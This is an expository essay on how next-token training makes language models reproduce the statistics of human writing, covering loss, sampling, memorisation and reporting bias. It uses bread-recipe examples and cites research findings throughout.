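# Language Models as Statistical Replicators of Human Texts

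## What it means to learn from descriptions of practice

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. A few hundred rounds produce an essay, a page of code or an answer to a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their developers start with a corpus, a collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code that now runs to trillions of tokens. They repeatedly adjust the model so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Engineers call this next-token training, or pretraining.

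Much of the training corpus describes things people do, such as baking, nursing, fixing engines and arguing over leases. Some of the people who do these things write about them, and the model is trained on that writing. Critics and builders of these models often cite this fact, but the conclusions they draw from it are of very uneven quality. The strongest sensible claim is the narrow one that next-token training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, not for succeeding at what they wrote about.

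### The recipe and the dough

A bread recipe might include the instruction "knead until smooth". Flour differs from bag to bag, so a cook following the recipe feels how sticky the dough is, decides whether to add a little flour, and stops when the surface feels smooth. The recipe gives the endpoint and leaves the rest to a reader who can handle the dough. Some of what the cook knows would be hard to write down, and the sociologist Harry Collins and others call such knowledge tacit.

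In training, the model receives a bread recipe up to "knead until" and assigns probabilities to possible next words. If it gave a low probability to "smooth", the word the author wrote next, the training procedure adjusts the model to raise it. The procedure never tests the advice on real dough. If the author mistakenly wrote "two minutes" where the dough needs ten, a model that favored "ten" scores worse than one that favored "two". Across millions of recipes, such mistakes usually have little effect, because most writers give a time that works. But if most writers make the same mistake, the model still scores best on recipes by repeating it.

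This claim about what gets a high score does not establish what a model can learn, though people often treat it as if it did. Recipe writers were mostly describing real dough, so a model that has learned something about how dough behaves may predict their sentences better. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) likewise treats text as a compressed, indirect record of processes that a learner might partly reconstruct. But the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes text as holding a small but important fraction of what people know about the world, the part they found worth sharing.

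Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turn one piece of this into mathematics. Their subject is the meaning a speaker intends. A speaker in some context C has a meaning M in mind and produces an utterance U. The uncertainty about M that remains for someone who has only the words splits in two:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that even a listener who was present would face, which Cheng and Cotterell assume is small because people mostly understand each other. The second term is the ambiguity that the situation would have resolved. Their example, from Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "bring me the slab". From this uncertainty they derive an upper limit on how often any decoder, even a perfect learner with unlimited text, can recover the intended meaning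 from the words alone.

The result is solid but narrower than it may seem. In their model, the context C includes earlier conversation, and a language model usually reads a lot of surrounding text, which restores part of C. A recipe written for strangers also includes more of its context than a shout on a building site does, so how much is lost depends on the kind of text.

### Which stages of training the claim covers

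Next-token training produces a base model, which "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn this model into an assistant or an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line).

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example questions and answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives formulas for pretraining and fine-tuning that have the same form. Both add up the log-probabilities of given tokens, though fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the answer. *Controllable AI* (2026) likewise describes fine-tuning as a continuation of the same loss on a smaller, curated set.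 The claim therefore applies to this stage unchanged, because the model is still trained to reproduce text, although the texts are better.

Preference training is a mixed case. People rate a model's answers, or a scoring model predicts how people would rate them, and training pushes the model towards answers with higher ratings rather than towards matching human texts. But someone rating a bread recipe normally judges how it reads, without baking the bread.

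The claim does not extend to reinforcement learning with a real test of the outcome. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Preference training often uses the same method, with human taste as the score. If the score comes from running a program's tests, training rewards success directly. Text still matters because it gives the model its starting behaviour. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

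Few developers publish enough to show how training is divided among its stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. It documents the full training of six open models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Reinforcement learning came after that and took 4.7 days. The model acted in settings such as a search engine or a simulated customer, and a verifier scored the results. A final round of supervised fine-tuning took 8.6 days. Pretraining used most of the computing power.

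Those figures do not measure importance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The phrase "what people wrote" also does not fully describe K2's pretraining text, because about 10 trillion tokens of it are synthetic. Other models produced those tokens, often by rewriting or extending human sources, so K2 learns from the descriptions in them at second hand.

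### Three relations between text and practice

The claim has different consequences for texts other than recipes. A text can describe a practice, be left behind by one, or be the practice itself.

Recipes, manuals and memoirs describe a practice. Their writers stepped back from the activity and chose what to mention with a reader in mind. The claim that language models learn from descriptions of practice, rather than from practice itself, applies fully to these texts. A model trained on them learns about the activity through the writer's choices, and the text seldom shows whether the advice works.

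Text left behind by a practice includes server logs, hospital charts and the change histories of software projects. People produce it in the course of the work, usually without meaning to explain anything. It is often a more faithful record than a manual of what happened and in what order, but it explains much less about why. For example, the K2 Team found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase together with the discussion around them, preserve a project's history in detail but not the reasoning behind each change. The team had another model add task descriptions, the developer's thoughts before each edit and closing summaries to about 21 million pull requests. Placing this text around the real code produced 14.6 million documents. The invented thoughts are presumably the sort of thing a developer might have thought, but no one can check them against what the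 developer did think.

Records also contain accidents, and a learner that copies them has no way to tell an accident from a part of the job. The same team trained its models on recorded sessions of a coding agent at work, and in every session the project sat in a folder called /workspace. In tests with the project somewhere else, the model still looked for /workspace. Tasks that did not name the folder took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. A model that learned by trial and error in the same folders might well have formed the same habit, so the team's deliberate choice of training data is stronger evidence. For most of the training on such sessions, it kept both successful and failed attempts, with only occasional filtering for correctness, because it thought even unverified sessions teach useful habits such as exploring a project and recovering from errors. That may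 be right, but it also means the model was trained to reproduce failed attempts in the same way as successful ones.

Sometimes writing a text is itself the practice, rather than a way of describing it. Writing down a valid proof proves the theorem, so a model that produces the right tokens has proved it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has a core program called the kernel that checks every step of a proof. The language's website describes a project called Tau Ceti in which people set the direction, AI contributors write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it had formulated the results in Lean.

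Next-token training does not check whether a proof is valid. A proof with one false line looks very much like a correct one, and training rewards the model for predicting whichever one is in the corpus. But a proof can be checked from its text alone, whereas testing a bread recipe requires baking. Developers can therefore attach a checker (anything outside the model that determines whether an attempt succeeded) and start to reward success directly.

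Programs and contracts fit this third relation less neatly than proofs do. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but whether the program does what the customer needed depends on the customer. A contract binds because particular people with the standing to agree to it have done so. The philosopher J. L. Austin called utterances of this sort performative, because saying the words in the right circumstances performs the act. If a model produces the same words and no parties agree to them, they bind nobody. One document can also stand in two relations at once. A published proof is the practice of proving, and it is also what remains of weeks of search after the dead ends are removed.

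### Who holds the claim, and who disputes it

Durt, Froese and Fuchs take the view closest to the one above in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*. They argue that models capture the statistical patterns of written language, which reflect human language use only in part and with distortions. They infer from the models' success that much human talk is already patterned, and that speakers rearrange ready-made pieces as in a collage. When they gave GPT-3, an early model, a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, its reply about anxiety and intrusive thoughts could pass for a participant's. They conclude that convincing talk about experience does not require experience. They also expect models to produce clichés, since statistical methods favour frequent associations. Their argument is mostly interpretation, with little experiment behind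 it, and it concerns models from several years ago.

Birhane and McGann (2024) go further in *Large Models of What?*, arguing that language is itself a practice, something people do together with bodies and with something at stake, so even a complete transcript of a conversation is only a trace of it. In their view, large claims for these models assume that a language is a complete thing one could capture and that data could contain all that matters about it. They reject both assumptions, writing that water taken out of a river is no longer the river. Their best example is "algospeak", the substitutes such as "unalive" for "dead" that people invent to get past automatic moderation. People do this because they badly want to go on talking, and on this view a model has no such want. This has force as an argument about whether models participate in language, but it has much less to do with whether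 a model's recipe works or its proof is valid, since neither requires the producer to have anything at stake.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, though he allowed that mathematics is different.

The most useful opposition comes from the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2025), who argue in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that models learn real grammatical structure but do not replace linguistic theory. One test uses sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A model that only tracked neighbouring words would tend to predict "is" after "cabinet", but GPT-2 gives the correct verb a higher probability in nearly all such sentences. In another experiment, researchers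 removed every instance of a rare construction ("a beautiful five days in Texas") from the training text, and the models still learned it to some extent.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to their critics in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, where they call the reasoning they oppose the "String Statistics Strawman". The argument is that language is a system that generates sentences from structure, that language models are statistical models trained on strings of words, and that linguists have known since Chomsky's work in 1957 that the surface statistics of strings cannot capture such a system. Therefore the models do not capture it. Futrell and Mahowald argue that this last step fails because "trained on strings" does not entail "can only represent strings". Children learn language from sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. Futrell and Mahowald also warn against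 the "As Good As It Gets Assumption", which treats the limits of present research as limits in principle.

None of this contradicts the narrow claim, which Futrell and Mahowald don't need to deny, but it does show that how a model was trained doesn't by itself establish what the model cannot contain. Their evidence is limited, though, because it concerns grammar. Grammar is a property of sentences, so a corpus of sentences contains direct examples of it, whereas all it contains about dough is what people wrote down.

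## How next-token training turns texts into probabilities

Suppose a recipe in the corpus contains the sentence "Leave the dough somewhere warm." In one training step, a program splits the text into tokens and gives the model those through "somewhere". The model, a network of often billions of adjustable numbers called weights, uses these tokens to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so every token gets a positive probability and the probabilities add up to 1.

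If the model gives "warm", the actual next token, a probability of 0.2, the loss on this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The loss would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and zero at a probability of 1. The program then calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After this step, the probability of "warm" in this context is slightly above 0.2, and the combined probability of the other tokens is slightly lower than before. Real training runs process many passages per step, score the prediction at every position and average the adjustments.

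Next-token probabilities also give a probability for a whole text, through the chain rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If "somewhere" has probability 0.1 after "Leave the dough", and "warm" then has probability 0.7, the pair "somewhere warm" has probability 0.07. These products shrink quickly, so a passage of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.005. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Lowering the total loss on the tokens is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole corpus.

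### What the loss rewards

Imagine that 100 writers in the corpus wrote "Leave the dough somewhere", and that 70 of them went on with "warm" and 30 with "cool". (Dough rises faster in a warm place, but many bakers prefer the flavour of a slow rise.) If the model gives "warm" 0.7 and "cool" 0.3, its loss is 0.36 in each of the 70 cases and 1.20 in each of the 30, which averages 0.61. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Other predictions do worse:

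| Probability of "warm" | Probability of "cool" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.64 |

Giving the majority word a probability above 70 percent lowers the loss a little in 70 cases but raises it a lot in the other 30. A model certain of the majority word would give "cool" a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite the first time a writer used "cool".

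Training settles at 0.7 because the upward and downward adjustments to the score for "warm" balance there. Let q be the current probability of "warm". With the softmax, each "warm" in the corpus raises the score in proportion to 1 − q, and each "cool" lowers it in proportion to q. At q = 0.9, the 70 increases total 7 and the 30 decreases total 27, so the score falls. At q = 0.7, both total 21, so the score doesn't change.

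As with the kneading times, the loss doesn't depend on how the bread turns out. Even if a cool place made better bread in every kitchen, a model that gave "cool" a probability of 0.9 would still have the worst loss in the table.

The general formula is the cross-entropy. Write p for the frequencies in the corpus and q for the model's probabilities:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy, the unpredictability of the corpus. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the corpus and is zero only when the two match. In the example, the 0.76 consists of 0.61 of entropy and 0.15 of divergence. Training can reduce only the divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that adding weights and data also leaves the entropy unchanged.

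A developer who sees a loss of 0.76 can't tell how much of it is entropy. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that separating entropy from the rest of the loss requires asking people. Jacobs and Grobol (2026) do something close to the 100-writers example in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. They compared people's answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 3,085 unfinished sentences that at least 100 people each had continued with one word. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often wrote "hive", while the largest model gave the highest probability to "swarm".

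The model's probabilities correlated moderately with the human counts, at 0.49. The model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people had given. Larger models fitted better, though the largest had 2.8 billion weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Part of the gap may also arise because the models were trained to match web text rather than volunteers' completions of short laboratory sentences. The human counts have limits too. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) finds that model probabilities predict reading effort better than such counts do, partly because the counts are coarse. For example, a hundred answers can't distinguish a word that one person in 500 would use from a word that nobody would use.

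### Average, most probable and typical text

If half of all recipes said "warm" and half said "cool", next-token training would give each word a probability of about 0.5 and give "lukewarm", which nobody wrote, next to nothing. The common claim that language models produce the average of the internet is therefore misleading, since the average of these recipes might be "lukewarm".

Models do not in general produce the most probable text either, though that is a better guess. Suppose a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 110 billion times likelier than any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ sequences with exactly 70 heads, and only one with 100. About 98% of the time, the coin will land heads between 60 and 80 times, and 100 heads will almost certainly never occur.

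Information theorists use the word "typical" for the runs that do turn up. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition, under which a sequence is typical if its average loss per symbol is close to the entropy of the source. A run with 70 heads has an average loss of 0.61 nats per toss, exactly the coin's entropy. The run of 100 heads has an average loss of 0.36, so it is too predictable to be typical. In language, too, the most probable sequence can be atypical. The paper cites a translation experiment in which the most probable output was usually the empty string. This can happen because the probability of a real translation is split among thousands of good wordings, each of which can end up less probable than the single empty string.

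### Temperature and repetition

Software picks each token using the model's probabilities. If it samples in proportion to them, "warm" follows "Leave the dough somewhere" about 70% of the time. If it always takes the most likely token, "warm" follows every time, and "cool", which 30 of the writers preferred, never appears. A setting called temperature (T) covers the range in between. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

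If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at temperature T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and as T approaches zero the first token's probability approaches 1. A small change at each token can make a whole text untypical. At T = 0.5, a coin with a 70% chance of heads becomes one with an 84% chance, which gives about 84 heads in 100 tosses. The original coin gives at least 84 heads in roughly one of every thousand such runs.

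Searching for the most likely continuation worked badly with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, though engineers had once expected this method to give the best text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. When the software always took the most likely token, 74% of the passages ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Each repetition raised the probability of another. Plain sampling avoided the loops but drifted into nonsense, including a migrating creature called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues attributed the nonsense to the model giving too much combined probability to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to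 a chosen total, such as 0.95.

They also conjectured that human writing isn't the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but the effect doesn't require such avoidance, since the coin almost never produces its most probable run either.

That was in 2019, and later chatbots loop far less, but the problem came back in small models that write out long chains of reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to a 1.5-billion-weight model that had learned from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. When the software always picked the most likely token, the small model looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. Their explanation follows from frequency matching. Suppose the teacher takes the useful next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other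 30%. If the small model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it minimizes its loss by giving each step a probability of 14% and the restatement 30%. Software that always picks the most likely option will then restate the fact forever. A higher temperature breaks the loop, but the small model still gives the useful step too little probability, and its answers stay long.

Dull output therefore doesn't show that next-token training itself favours dullness. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the probability that two answers to the same prompt coincide. They prove that the model's probability differs from its source's by at most the square root of the divergence, which limits how far the training can favour dullness. In the dough example, two writers agree with probability 0.58 and two samples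 from the 0.9 model agree with probability 0.82, a difference of 0.24, which is within the limit of 0.39.

This is less reassuring for long texts, because the divergences add up from token to token. An error of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the limit then exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Ahmed and Singh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, where they find that even an accurate model can generate long texts that are much more or much less predictable than human texts. Preference training can narrow the range further.

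### How a prompt selects what is typical

The 70 and 30 writers were not all alike. Suppose 60 of the 100 were home cooks, of whom 57 wrote "warm", and 40 were professional bakers, of whom 27 wrote "cool". The totals are still 70 and 30. But if the text before the phrase mentions a bakery's night shift, the reader can be fairly sure that a professional is writing, and "cool" becomes the likelier word at about 0.68. In symbols:

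P(next | context) = Σ P(writer | context) × P(next | writer, context)

The sum runs over the kinds of writer who might have produced the context. Engineers call this use of the context conditioning, and it also lowers the entropy. If the context always showed which kind of baker was writing, a model could reach an average loss of 0.37 nats instead of 0.61. The unpredictability that training can't remove therefore depends on how much context the model has. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that this entropy keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the context gets longer.

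The formula describes an ideal predictor, and a real network may not behave like one. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, contradictions included. Each of its 10,000 articles had one author, whom the text never identified. Andreas trained a small network on the articles and sampled new ones from it. Of the new articles, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third, so the network had not blended the three into one. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first kind, 89% of the output matched that kind of author's beliefs. Andreas concedes that real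 writers are much messier than this.

With real web text, the effect is weaker but easy to measure. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. They then asked the model common-sense questions with different addresses in front. It scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The weights were the same each time, so the score depends on the context as well as the model. In a broader set of tests, addresses they made up for each task also helped. These addresses did almost nothing for a model trained on the same pages without addresses, because a cue in the prompt works only if training has linked it to a kind of text.

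Chatbots rely on the same mechanism. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that a developer can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by giving it a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant and letting it write the assistant's next turn. The most probable continuation is a helpful answer. Because the model is continuing one particular sort of document, what is typical of the whole corpus hardly matters.

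### Copying and generalising

Almost every prompt is new. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten, and the largest corpora contain on the order of 10¹³ tokens. A program that only counted what followed each sequence in the corpus could not predict what follows most prompts. A neural network can, because it uses the same weights for all contexts. The training step that raised the probability of "warm" after "Leave the dough somewhere" also changes the prediction after "Put the yeast somewhere". Generalising means giving sensible probabilities in contexts that the corpus never contained. It works well for regularities such as grammar or what dough needs, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact like a stranger's birthday, which is one reason models make errors on rare facts.

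Jacobs and Grobol found some evidence that larger models rely less on counting. They ranked possible next words by how often they followed the preceding few words in Wikipedia, and compared this ranking with the models' own. The correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

Models also copy text from their training corpus, but this is hard to recognise because a model can reproduce a sentence simply because it is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) separate the two by also testing similar texts that the model can't have seen. They used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus. They gave it 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the corpus and 5,000 passages from entries that postdate the corpus, and it continued each one by choosing the most likely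 token at every step. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was ordinary predictability. Over 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% rests on a single passage that turned out to match training text.

The figure of less than one passage in a hundred is an average over Wikipedia, and individual books vary widely. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave to each book with those it gave to a newer book by the same author. They count 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised, because the model gave those parts higher probabilities than anything comparable in the newer book. The model would produce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. They found practically no memorisation of another thriller, *Killer Instinct*.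 The more famous *Da Vinci Code* presumably has many more copies and quotations online.

Other figures also need a comparison. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 7% to 15% of ordinary chatbot output also appears word for word on the internet, with far more in explanatory writing than in fiction. It counts matches of at least 50 characters, only about ten tokens, so some of them are probably stock phrases that any fluent writer might produce.

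*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including several versions of ChatGPT, on lines of code where programmers had once made an error. Correct and faulty completions were about equally common, and 44% of the faults were identical to the historical ones. A model might reproduce an old bug because it memorised that file, or because programmers often make that mistake in similar lines and the model generalised from those. Counting identical bugs can't distinguish these explanations without a matching set of bugs that were not in the models' training data.

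## What written accounts leave out

Next-token training fits a model to the frequencies in its corpus, so any mismatch between those frequencies and the world carries over into the training target. Bread recipes almost never tell the cook to take the flour out of the bag, though every cook does it. They rarely describe the failed loaves that came before the final recipe, and none fully conveys how the dough should feel. These omissions have different causes, and more text helps with some much more than others.

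### What everybody knows

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used word counts from about a trillion words of web text to see how often people mention ordinary facts of life. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time", and people's heads came up 400 times as often as their spleens. They use the term "reporting bias" for this kind of mismatch between how often people write about something and how common it is.

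Their strongest example compares how often web text mentions crashes with how often crashes happen. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. There were fewer than three mentions per motorcycle crash and more than 7,000 per plane crash. The comparison is rough, because web pages also discuss other years and countries, but that could hardly account for a difference this large. The number of mentions is how often an event happens multiplied by how often people mention it each time, so counting mentions can't separate the two.

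The philosopher Paul Grice explained why people leave out the obvious. He described conversation as cooperative, with speakers following unspoken maxims. They give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds for (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and speak clearly (manner). People don't mention that they are breathing because listeners already assume it. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also prefer to write about what they value. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed, even though no reader already knows the second number.

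*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel et al., 2026) applies Grice's maxims to image captions. Someone posting a photo of two pets will normally write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", which would add a detail nobody asked for and leave it unclear whose left was meant. By the same reasoning, captions should seldom count things, mention what is absent, or say what happened before or after the picture was taken.

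To check this, Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, for spatial phrases such as "right of" and found them in 0.3% of captions. Some matches were irrelevant ("right of way"), so they read a sample of 100 and counted those that described a spatial relation visible in the image, which lowered the estimate to 0.1%. The same procedure gave 1.7% for counting, 0.2% for before-and-after relations and 0.1% for negation. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions. These figures are rough because the samples had only 100 captions, and a list of phrases will miss some spatial descriptions, but such descriptions are clearly rare.

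They then gave models questions about images that required each kind of information, such as whether one household object was on, under, left of or right of another. People answered essentially all of them correctly, and open models scored 54 percentage points lower on average. The OpenCLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and were trained entirely on LAION data, were the weakest. They scored between 26% and 31% on the spatial questions, where guessing gives 25%. On negation they scored about 12%, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word "not".

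Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion images. Larger models and those trained on more data did no better on spatial or before-and-after questions and only slightly better on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out the same things.

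Asking people for the missing information worked much better. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption 100 photos under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an older caption dataset, only 2 captions in 100 contained a negation and 2 a before-and-after relation. When the researchers asked for these, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Counting rose from 23 to 39 and spatial description from 8 to 14. To test whether such data would improve a model, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. It then scored 54.4% on counting, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary training data. The gain was small, and the counting examples came from an existing set of questions rather than from the new captions.

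The paper's title overstates these results. On the spatial questions, size helped LLaVA-1.5, whose larger version scored 62% and smaller version 38%. The 2024 commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored above 90% on those questions, though both did badly on negation. Their developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or better captions made the difference. Other researchers blame the way models like OpenCLIP learn, since a model can often match an image to its caption without using a phrase like "left of". The results do show that more captions of the same kind did not fix this family of models.

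Captions are also an extreme case, because the reader can see the picture and the writer needn't describe it in full. Evidence from models trained only on text is more encouraging, at least for large ones. For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". For objects with one typical colour, the colour word most often attached to the object in books was right 44% of the time. The best text-only models they tested did no better.

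An earlier experiment had even worse results. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared the actual frequencies of human actions with the scores that three small models gave them. The models' scores were further from the actual frequencies than plain word counts were, mostly because the models overestimated how often rare events such as dying happen. When Shwartz and Choi asked one version of GPT-2 what happened after a man turned on a faucet, one of its answers was that the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

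Much larger models did far better on the colour test. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave it to text-only models with up to 540 billion weights in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). With five examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model chose the right colour for 82% of the single-colour objects and the largest PaLM model for 81%. The smallest GPT-3 model was right for only 20%. As the models grew, their answers agreed increasingly with people's judgements, while their agreement with the book counts levelled off or fell.

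Reporting bias can badly distort word counts while leaving the underlying fact recoverable. The book counts cover only colour words that come directly before the noun, whereas a model is trained on whole passages, some of which presumably mention that ripe bananas are yellow. Liu and colleagues also suggest that large models may have learned what "most" implies in a question about most bananas. Other common knowledge appears in text only as an assumption. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and that nobody would write "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" unless dropped glasses usually broke.

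Sensory qualities seem to be harder for language models. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites a study in which text-only models' ratings of words matched people's less closely on sensory and movement features than on others. Gaps in the text may be only part of the problem. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models also trained on images did no better at telling sensory contrasts apart than their text-only counterparts, and the best score, 72%, came from BERT, an early text-only model.

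### What didn't work

Recipe writers leave out their failed loaves, even though readers don't already know about the failures and could often learn from them. Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as is needed and no more, therefore doesn't explain the omission.

Gordon and Van Durme found the phrase "won the race" 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Embarrassment about losing can't fully explain the gap, because neutral phrases such as "entered the race" together appeared only 22,512 times. They also found "won the academy award" more than three times as often as "nominated for the academy award", although every winner has to be nominated first. A similar gap caused an error in Cyc, an early project to build a database of common sense. Its software inferred that everyone born before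 1900 was famous, because everyone in the database from that period was.

Suppose 100 people try a difficult loaf and half of them fail. If half of the successful bakers write about it online and only a tenth of the others do, the web gains 25 reports of success and 5 of failure. In general, if s is the true success rate, and a and b are the chances that someone writes up a success and a failure, then

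success rate in the text = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Here the result is 83%, but the true rate is 50%. A million more posts of the same kind would leave the result at 83%, and next-token training would teach a model that figure. Correcting it would require outside evidence about a and b.

Writers sometimes favour failure instead. They are much more likely to mention a plane that crashed than one that landed, and they write far more about being late than about being on time. In these cases, as with the races, people write about the exception. Most competitors lose and nearly all planes land, so wins and crashes are both overrepresented in the text.

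Most ideas in research and programming fail, and written accounts probably leave out many of these failures. Studies that find no effect tend to stay in the researcher's files, which scientists call the "file-drawer problem". Programmers often combine their intermediate changes into one clean change before adding it to a project, which removes the false starts from the main history.

Some failures do leave a public record. Help forums consist largely of people describing what went wrong. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a large dataset partly from records of rejection, such as code changes that a project's maintainers declined and papers that a conference turned down. But someone had to finish and submit each of those. An idea that a researcher gave up after two days usually leaves no public trace.

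### What practitioners know but haven't said

Even a writer who tried to record everything, including obvious steps and failures, would miss something. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true, and argued that the first doesn't reduce to the second. If acting skilfully always meant consulting a rule first, then choosing and applying the rule would itself take skill, which would require another rule, and so on without end. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made the related point that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face at once but can rarely explain how.

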